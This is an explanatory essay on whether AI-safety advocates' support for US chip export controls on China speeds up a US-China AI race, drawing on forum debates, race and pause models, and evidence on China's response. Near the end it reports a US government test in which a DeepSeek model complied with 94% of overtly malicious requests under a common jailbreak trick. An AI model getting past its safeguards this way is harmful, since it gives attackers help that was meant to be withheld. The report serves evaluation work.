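# Does hawkish China policy work by AI safety advocates speed up a US-China AI race?

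## The policies in dispute and the charge against them

In October 2022 the United States began to cut China off from the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. These chip controls are a form of export control, a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods or technology to a foreign country or requires a license for it. Some people who argued for the controls had entered US policy because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Many had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded and staffed much of the work on AI safety policy. Critics, many of them from the same movement, say this advocacy has made the danger worse by feeding race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to develop AI faster and less carefully because each fears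 the other will get there first. Defenders reply that the controls allow more time for safety work and give the US government something to bargain with.

### What the controls cover

An advanced AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. The best known are the American company Nvidia's graphics processing units. Training a language model consists almost entirely of such arithmetic, so developers link thousands of chips together and run them for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes chips. Compute is the processing power used for both. More compute has tended to yield more capable models. Governments can restrict compute more easily than the other inputs to AI, such as algorithms, which can be emailed across borders, because only a handful of factories can make leading chips.

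The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rules on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Exporters now needed a licence to send China any finished chip that met a performance threshold, or any computer containing one. To meet the threshold, a chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, also had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992.

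Chipmaking equipment came under separate provisions. Suppliers needed a licence to deliver to any factory in China that made logic chips of an advanced design at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips past stated limits. Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial", while the Bureau would judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans also needed a licence to support work at these factories. A ban on finished chips hurts Chinese AI developers soon, while the equipment rules limit China's ability to make replacements years later.

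Earlier US rules had barred such sales only to China's military. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh, 2022) relays an explanation from Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen argued that China deliberately blurs the line between military and civilian organisations, so the US government gave up trying to tell them apart and blocked sales to the whole country.

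Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose slower links to other chips kept them under the data-exchange test. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped that test and began to count performance density, or processing performance relative to chip area. It also restricted more chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries to make resale harder. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new rules. Phenomenal World (2025) described it as short of the best but extremely valuable for inference. In December 2024 the Bureau restricted the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and blacklisted 140 more entities. The Trump administration has since eased some of these controls. In December 2025 the president announced that it would license sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China. Brookings' *If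 superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* partly defends that decision.

In 2022 the Bureau justified the rules by citing weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision-making, and surveillance and other human rights abuses. It did not mention that people might lose control of AI. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) tied the rules to a new policy of "technology containment" that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had previewed three weeks earlier.

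### Three activities under one word

People on both sides of the argument call the advocates of these rules hawkish, meaning that they prefer restricting or dominating China to accommodating it. The word covers three distinct activities: denying China technology, as the chip controls do; building up American AI with public money, data centres or government contracts; and telling policymakers that the United States is in a race and must win it.

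They often travel together. David Feith, in testimony to a Senate committee in June 2026, put the case for export controls alongside the statement that America must win the AI race with China. But a person can support denial and want nothing to do with the other two. The essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* rests its case on proliferation: the fewer hands that hold powerful AI, the lower the risk to humanity. Its author separates supporters who care only about that risk from China hawks and protectionists, and claims a place somewhere in the middle. The same author sees no clear safety reason to hold back today's most advanced Chinese models, and would let Chinese companies rent American chips over the internet, with monitoring for dangerous uses, while banning the sale of the chips themselves. That is a long way from a plan to win a race. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities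 for AGI* likewise lists a Manhattan Project to beat China, controls on China's compute and international coordination as distinct proposals, each with a kernel of truth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.)

Policies that Washington adopts for separate motives may still have overlapping effects in Beijing. Zilan Qian argued that Americans who classify export controls as "AI safety" damage the cause of AI safety in China. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, concedes that controls create winners and losers, and that nobody should expect Chinese researchers to welcome them.

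### From a forum question to an accusation

Clare raised doubts within a week of the first rules. In a post on 14 October 2022 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Clare asked how the rules would affect existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Clare was unsure whether the controls would slow Chinese AI for years or decades, and thought they might eventually spur a powerful Chinese industry wholly separate from America's. Clare also thought they could make war more likely, because two countries that depend less on each other's supply chains lose less by fighting. But if the danger comes when a rising power overtakes an established one, delaying that moment could make conflict less likely.

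Geoffrey Miller, who had taught online classes at a Chinese university, replied with the first plain version of the charge. Miller wrote that the rules would signal to China that the United States considered itself to be in an AI arms race, and that if the aim was to make China invest even more in AI, "this seems like a great way to do it". Miller cautioned that this was not an expert's view. A commenter called aogara expected the controls to slow China by a few years but reduce US influence later, since a China that no longer bought American chips would have no reason to accept safety standards in exchange for them. On that view, the lost influence matters more the longer AGI takes to arrive. Aogara also assumed that China cared little about existential risk from AI. Another commenter, ofer, asked for evidence and pointed to principles that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence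 published in 2019, which call for long-term research on the risks of superintelligence and for avoiding a "malicious AI race". Charles He doubted that EA-style fears about AI had influenced the Biden administration at all.

Critics outside the movement made the charge more harshly. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), by Jacob Davis, attributed the controls largely to longtermists, who consider improving the far future a key moral priority and many of whom work on AI risk. Davis cited public documents and the careers of people who had moved between EA-linked institutions and the White House. A follow-up in February 2024, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, named the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank with money from the EA-linked funder Open Philanthropy, as the body that had steered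 the policy.

When Mohammad Ismam Huda (2023) linked the first article on the EA Forum, a commenter disputed several of its claims. The commenter argued that the controls had not devastated global supply chains, since China had perhaps a tenth of the chip market and most factories had spare capacity. They also denied that the controls had failed, because although Nvidia was selling China weakened chips, the gap between those and the best chips would grow. They disagreed with Davis that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt was a longtermist. But they accepted the two points that matter most to the charge: that CSET had been a major contributor to the October 2022 rules, and that tension between China and the West had risen, which they called "fairly concerning".

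Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, made a narrower complaint that August, about language alone. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had written in its newsletter that the US and China were competing for chips and that "China" had made several efforts to keep its access, including smuggling and investment in domestic factories. Sourbut objected that no single actor called China had done all of this. Companies were buying the chips, and Google worried far more about Microsoft's supply than about Alibaba's. Sourbut argued that describing this as a contest between two nations was inaccurate and primed readers for conflict when governments were as likely to defuse a race as to worsen one. A reader replied that this understated the role of governments, which had shaped the chip industry from its beginnings and clearly cared which country's firms had chips. Sourbut granted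 that governments influenced the supply of chips but maintained that they had so far had little say in how companies developed AI.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The argument intensified on 19 November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its yearly recommendations. The top recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that lets the Pentagon move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Neither measure dealt with safety. All 12 commissioners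 approved the report.

That sentence combined two of the three activities, build-up and race talk. Denial appeared in the fourth of the ten key recommendations, where the commission asked for more staff to enforce export controls, a duty to inform Congress of certain licences within 30 days, and a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technology.

Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported for Reuters the reasoning that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about the politics of AI, found no evidence of this in the full report of almost 800 pages. The report mentioned AGI a handful of times, always when recommending that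 the United States race to build it. China's national AI plan of 2017 does set the goal of leading the world by 2030, but Lovely read its targets, such as an industry worth a trillion yuan, as ordinary industrial ambition. Lovely also listed technical blunders in the report, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", and compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States, though it did not.

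The blunders are embarrassing but prove little about China. The 2017 plan is also weak evidence because, as one reader objected, almost everyone's view of AI had changed since then. Lovely agreed that it was not the best guide to Chinese intentions. The missing evidence is the serious criticism, and a commissioner later came close to conceding it. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the project, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the case put to fellow commissioners was that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how far China had advanced. That argument supports taking precautions whether or not China is racing. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks and said most people would rather the US government had it than China's.

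### The quarrel inside the movement

The recommendation distressed people on the EA Forum. Several blamed their own community, mainly because of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had also worked at EA institutions. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* had urged the United States to stay ahead of China in developing superintelligence. Jan Kulveit wrote in the thread *Ben_West's Quick takes* that this one act might plausibly be harmful enough to make the total impact of EA negative. Others disputed the connection. David Mathers searched the report and did not find Aschenbrenner's name. Michael Dickens checked the list of witnesses and found one organisation close to EA, CSET, whose two testimonies did not clearly urge an arms race on a quick reading. Dickens argued that if the commission had listened to typical EA members, it would have worried much more about AI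 that does not do what its makers intend.

Export controls entered the dispute in the comments on *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Larks, 2024). Karthik Tadepalli asked whether advocating them was really different from advocating an arms race. Tadepalli argued that controls were a declaration of hostility and forced the two economies apart, which left each country with less to lose from an arms race and more to gain. "If you wanted to prevent an arms race you couldn't pick a worse policy", Tadepalli wrote. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, would not go that far, but had thought from the start that the work on export controls was "likely to exacerbate arms race dynamics", and still did. Habryka had also come to believe that future efforts of this kind would probably do net harm, partly because others celebrated the controls as a triumph of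 EA policy work, but more because of the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a leading EA donor.

In West's thread, the commenter Dicentra defended CSET's record, saying its researchers had spent their early years debunking inflated claims about Chinese AI, in part because false fears in Washington might start a race. Dicentra called the export controls more ambiguous, but said they set China back without directly moving the United States closer to AGI. Habryka replied that the controls were "a pretty central example of hawkishness" and a natural forerunner of the commission's proposal, since everything Habryka had read in their favour was about beating China. The two were partly discussing different things, since Dicentra was describing a policy of holding China back without building up American AI, and Habryka was describing the race talk used to promote it.

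Most of these exchanges bundle together four claims, any of which could be false while the others hold.

1. *Safety-motivated people changed policy.* Jacobin showed that they held relevant jobs and published relevant proposals. It is a further step to show that the Biden administration would have adopted weaker or later controls without them.
2. *The policy, or the rhetoric around it, increased rivalry.* China had set its goal of leading the world in AI five years before the first chip controls, so the test is what Chinese leaders and companies did differently afterwards.
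3. *That rivalry made AI development faster or less careful.* Two governments can grow more hostile without any laboratory skipping a safety test. If Sourbut is right that companies mainly race the competitor down the road, hostility between capitals may change their pace rather little, and the controls slow one side directly.
4. *The harm exceeds the time and leverage gained.* Someone could accept everything above and still support the controls, on the ground that a slower China, or one with more reason to prefer a deal to no deal, is worth the added tension.

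## What theory says about restricting a rival

If chip controls slow China down, American developers have more time to be careful, but if the controls also make China more hostile, both sides have more reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a small model to weigh these two effects against each other. The paper does not discuss chip controls, so applying its model to them is an illustration.

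### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has some capability for building AI and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

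Suppose both teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can set its safety 0.2 higher than its rival's and still tie. If the leader sets its safety at s, the trailing team can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − D, for a score of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it scores s(1 − e). It prefers to lose as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

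With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win with a level just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3, compared with 0.25 for losing.

Now suppose that chip controls raise the lead to 0.3.

| Case | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
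| Enmity rises a little | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Enmity rises in proportion | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Enmity rises a lot | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

In the model, safety depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity. Here the lead has grown by half, so the controls make the race safer if enmity grows by less than half and more dangerous if it grows by more. Defenders and critics can therefore accept the same model and still disagree, because nobody has measured either change. The relevant enmity is the trailing team's, because the more Chinese decision-makers dread an American victory, the less cautious the leader can be. Miller's early warning about the signal the controls would send was in effect about this dread.

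Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging projects. Sharing technology would also shrink the lead, but they did not examine that trade-off, because their model assigns each team's capability at random and does not let governments change the lead. They also found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This complicates the case for a deal that depends on inspections, though they noted that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

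### Who spends the lead

D is the gap between the top two teams, whatever their nationality, so holding China back does not change it if the runner-up is another American laboratory. Suppose the leader is 0.05 ahead of an American competitor whose enmity is 0.2, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese competitor whose enmity is 0.5. The American competitor would undercut any safety level above 0.25, and the Chinese one any level above 0.4. The leader therefore has to settle for 0.25, which leaves a 75% risk. Controls that push the Chinese team further back do not reduce that risk, and the resentment they cause does not increase it unless the resentment becomes extreme. Competition at home also has a drawback, because splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, according to a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier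 AI* (2026).

In 2025 the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, how he could support export controls after warning about races. "The two things aren't really opposed", he replied. He argued that if the United States and China are neck and neck, both have strong economic and military reasons to keep pushing, and nothing stops them. Opponents of American safety laws say that slowing down would let China jump ahead, and Amodei thought they were right. A country can stay ahead by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its adversary back, which leaves more. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. A single law can bind all the American companies racing each other, but no authority can bind both the US and Chinese governments.

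Amodei conceded that the plan might be futile. He also accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought this almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. That is a fair reply to the worry that controls will eventually create a stronger Chinese chip industry, if his AI forecast is right. Should powerful AI take longer, aogara's worry about lost American influence becomes relevant again.

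The case is weakest where it depends on legislation. Export controls remove one argument against safety laws, but legislators would still have to pass those laws, and a company that pauses on its own loses ground to its American rivals. The two-year lead was also hypothetical. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed a lead of four to eight months, so a six-month delay could use up most or all of it.

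Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy. In the same interview, Amodei called the Chinese company DeepSeek a new competitor and urged a ban on the H20 chip. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and says the company was preparing a public listing. These agreements and the planned listing give Anthropic a reason to want a competitor short of chips, but also a reason not to use any lead to pause. The second reason is the bigger problem for Amodei's argument, which depends on American companies stopping for a while.

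His claim that evenly matched rivals cannot hold back fits the 2013 model, in which tied teams forgo safety entirely. But each team in that model chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Tied firms in this model can both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far ahead of safety, but they race once the gap grows too wide.

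Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's AI can too, pushing a rival back carries another danger, because the rival may take more risks to catch up. In the model, a team that is behind can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader. Similarly, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though people playing a game are weak evidence about governments.

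### Leverage against trust

Many defenders want the controls for a different purpose, to get China to negotiate. In 2026, after Washington began to ease the rules, two people on the EA Forum argued over whether the controls can do this. One, who was neither Chinese nor American, thought the easing was probably good for humanity. This person argued that if superintelligence might be near, the world needed an international pause, which hostile acts in AI would make harder to arrange.

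The other, who works on export control policy, replied that a pause requires leverage first. China will agree only if the alternative is "a race they're losing", and with equal compute it would be well placed to race. Countries disarm as part of a treaty, the specialist wrote, not before one. The specialist added that the controls had already done their main diplomatic damage, and that easing them would give up the US advantage without restoring China's trust.

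The sceptic answered that a deal takes both leverage and trust, and that trust is scarcer because the United States has plenty of leverage from its general power. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration had intended to offer China a pause, so the controls were not serving as a bargaining chip. The sceptic also argued that lifting them would restore some trust. When President Trump partly reversed his tariffs in 2025, markets partly recovered, even though everyone knew he might change his mind again. The two countries had also gone from fighting each other in Korea in the 1950s to normal trade relations in 2000.

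The sceptic is more convincing on whether the controls cause resentment once or repeatedly. They would cause it only once if Washington then left the rules alone, but by the specialist's own account it tightened them in 2023 and again in 2024. As new chips appear, it has to keep deciding what to restrict. It is harder to judge how much resentment each round causes. The specialist compared the controls to ordinary restrictions on fighter jets, nuclear technology and satellite parts. The sceptic thought chips were more like oil or steel, which have military uses but which countries normally withhold only from states they treat as outcasts.

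The sceptic also objected that successful controls could make a deal harder. Chinese leaders are unlikely to accept permanent second place, since the official history of the People's Republic describes a century of humiliation by technologically superior powers. Any pause would therefore have to set the same ceiling for both countries, and the United States would have to either wait for China to reach it or cut back its own AI. The larger the American lead, the more the United States would have to give up. The sceptic wondered whether this was why the superpowers signed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

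*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leader and a follower, either of which might secretly break it. Its results support part of each position. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader has those 12 months to discover cheating and restart. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal compute therefore makes a pause harder to police, which supports the specialist's position.

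But Gan also varied how much control each side would expect to win if the pause collapsed into an open race. With an even split, the pause can hold until month 18.9. If the leader would win 55% of control, it can hold only until month 10.8, and at 60%, only until month 2.9. A follower that gains less from the agreement has more reason to cheat, which is close to the sceptic's point about lopsided deals.

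The two effects are of similar size in the model. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter, which represents hardware restrictions, adds 1.5 months to its catch-up time. Raising expected control from 50% to 55% adds about two months to the time the leader needs to respond. The comparison shows that a longer lead is different from a more durable agreement, but it does not establish whether chip controls help a deal, because Gan ran these cases separately and chose the national payoffs for illustration.

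Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued, like the sceptic, that China will reject any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently second. Like the specialist, they wanted leverage, and said the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to win a mutual deal. A threat gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would remove the threat, so controls that Washington imposes whatever China does, to keep it behind indefinitely, give it no such reason. The sceptic had similarly suggested proposing an international framework first, then imposing controls explicitly because China refused it, much as the West tied its sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine.

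Inspection could replace some of the missing trust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China, centered on verification because the parties do not trust each other. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that verification needs no futuristic technology, because the two governments could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

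Both governments would still have to want a deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says Beijing has long sought a dialogue on AI safety but has little willingness to make and keep firm commitments. There is suspicion in Beijing too. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist describes reminding a counterpart there that the Americans and Soviets took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

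Amodei told ChinaTalk that truly compelling evidence of danger to every country might change the game, and that people who want a pause should make producing it their top priority. Theorists disagree about whether such evidence would be enough. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a higher risk does not deter players in races where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, lets the size of the winner's advantage vary. A player who loses without a catastrophe scores 1 minus that advantage, just as a loser in the 2013 model scores 1 minus enmity. If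 losing the race would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, warnings about the catastrophe have little effect.

### A deal or a lead

Whether controls look wise depends on their goal. Gan's model allows a rough comparison between a shared pause and an American lead spent on safety. In its main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone stops for 12 months and works on safety, the risk falls to 29%. If both stop for 12 months, it is only slightly lower, at 27%. But a mutual pause can last longer, because a leader pausing alone must restart before the follower overtakes it. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

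Controls make pausing alone somewhat more effective. If they slow the follower's research by a quarter, the leader can pause for 13.5 months and lower the risk to 24%. Gan took the starting risk from a scenario rather than estimating it. Gan also assumes that whichever country finishes first eliminates the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, even the 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% risk, because the follower still completes its dangerous development later.

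Another participant in the 2026 forum exchange granted that easing the controls might be best for someone who cared only about a mutual pause, though this was far from clear. But the participant argued that individuals can't choose their country's strategy and so have to allow for several. The participant thought the United States was much more likely to rely on its lead than to reach a deal, and that controls would help a lot in the first case and do little to prevent the second. The sceptic feared that controls could damage future negotiations and doubted that a deal was so much less likely. Their disagreement was largely about probabilities, and neither offered more than a personal estimate.

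Advocates do not always say which plan they have in mind. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi (2025) attacked the Trump administration for loosening chip rules, arguing that a government bent on winning the AI race should at least try to win it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that trying to win was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. A commenter explained that Zvi did not want anyone to build superintelligence soon and was showing people who did want to win that they should support controls too. This may be persuasive, but officials who accept the argument also accept its premise that the US should win the race, which supports building faster at home as much as denying chips to China. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, welcomed American blunders because they might delay AGI, but granted that keeping chips in Western hands could make a ban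 easier to enforce.

### How bad a Chinese victory would be

Some defenders would accept a somewhat higher risk of disaster to avoid a world dominated by Chinese AI. The scores in the 2013 model can be used to work out when that trade is worthwhile. Here e is now how bad an American thinks a Chinese victory would be, with disaster scored as 1. A policy that lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by y and raises the chance of disaster by x is worthwhile only if e × y is greater than x. For someone who thinks a Chinese victory is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), a 5-percentage-point rise in the risk of disaster is justified if the chance of a Chinese victory falls by more than 5 points. For someone who puts e at 0.2, it must fall by more than 25 points.

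Participants in the 2024 forum dispute over the Manhattan Project proposal argued over a similar calculation. One thought the better arguments for beating China mostly assumed that alignment, making AI do what its makers intend, would be fairly easy. Another replied that the probability of this would have to be overwhelming, since pushing for an arms race would be bad even if there was only a 5% chance that alignment was hard. The first answered that many of the hawks thought an AI aligned with "China's values" would be about as bad as a catastrophic failure of alignment, so a 5% chance of hard alignment would not settle the question for them if China was more likely than that to end up with such an AI. The first participant did not think this view was reasonable. The second remarked that China's values presumably include humans existing and mostly having good experiences.

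That last remark is a strong reason to put e well below 1. Amodei's judgement that authoritarian governments would not use powerful AI very well is a reason to put it above 0, but people in a badly governed world might one day govern it better. The 5% figure proves less than either participant suggested, because the policy should be judged by how much it changes each probability. If alignment is hard, a disaster may be likely even without an arms race, in which case racing would add less than five points to the risk. Similarly, a 10% chance of Chinese victory does little to justify the policy if the policy would only reduce it to 9%.

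Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the US would gain much by racing. They consider the loss of human control over AI alongside two older dangers of arms races, war and being overtaken by a rival, and point out that America could enter a race and lose it. They also argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American race would do little to prevent a Chinese victory, which is already unlikely, and might provoke China to compete. Chip controls are harder to judge than an outright race. If the lead they add outweighs the hostility they cause, and American companies use the extra time for safety, the controls reduce the risks of both disaster and Chinese victory, so there is no need to decide which is worse.

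## What happened as controls tightened and eased

Four years of tightening and easing offer some evidence of how much controls add to the US lead and how much hostility they cause, but other events make these effects hard to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first chip controls. Chinese companies would have invested in language models after that regardless of US policy, so comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of ChatGPT. It is more useful to separate what China was already doing before the controls from what would make no sense without them.

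### China's response

The Chinese government was paying to build a domestic chip industry long before 2022. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, notes that the Made in China 2025 strategy and the state's chip investment fund both began years earlier. The controls may still have sped up the chip programme. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that China accelerated the programme after losing access to American chips, but that it would take a decade or more to pay off. China's output is still small. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

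Chinese developers also found ways to get more from each chip. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, attributes their focus on efficiency to both "industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus". Alexander doubts that scarcity made them unusually efficient. He argues that researchers in both countries were already looking for every efficiency gain they could find, and that Chinese models needed as much compute as American ones of the same quality.

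One shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is normal practice and that some American companies had distilled Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). There was little to distil before ChatGPT, so we cannot tell from the timing whether the controls encouraged distillation.

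Open models, which anyone can download and run, are weak evidence that the controls had influence. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu released a large one, GLM-130B, in August 2022, two months before the rules. Chinese open models have since passed 10 billion downloads, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). But Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, even though the chip shortage continues.

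Smuggling is a response to the controls, since most Chinese companies could buy these chips legally until 2022. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Renting compute abroad was ordinary business before the controls, but it became a way around them because the rules covered chip sales but not remote use. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not legally import.

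The controls therefore created a black market and changed where Chinese companies train their models. It is harder to show that they made those companies less careful. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Both findings are worrying, but neither comes with a figure from before the controls to compare it with.

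### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Official plans suggest that the Chinese government mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent priorities are economic growth and an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit to a particular approach. The Chinese phrase for AGI also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic than "AGI" does in English.

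The Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would need. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, so some Chinese companies are racing even if the state is not. Alexander describes the national strategy as "fast follow", which means staying a year or two behind on models and winning by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner.

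Most of this evidence dates from spring 2026 or earlier, before the summer's rapid progress. Later signs are mixed. In September the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could now buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. A government that expected AGI within two or three years and intended to build it first would probably want every chip available. But companies that can rent better chips in Malaysia have less use for the H200, and a five-year plan would not mention a secret project. The evidence is stronger grounds for ruling out an open national race than for predicting what Chinese leaders would do if they came to share Washington's view of AGI.

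### How much time the controls have bought

In 2025, Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. He also cited projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, but only 10 times as much if it continued at the usual rate. The ratio would fall to about 2 if the United States allowed sales to China of one of Nvidia's most cost-effective chips.

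The research firm Rhodium Group published newer estimates in *Recursive Self-Denial* in December 2026. The paper compares the total compute installed in the United States with the total that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent. In one scenario, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. In the other, the US government stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

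| Estimate | What it compares | Tighter controls | Looser controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | Compute added in 2026 | 31× without smuggling, 10× with it | About 2× |
| Rhodium Group, 2026 | Total compute in 2027 | 12× | 7× |
| Rhodium Group, 2026 | Total compute in 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 17× | 5× |
| Rhodium Group, 2026 | Total compute in 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows fast | 5× | 3× |

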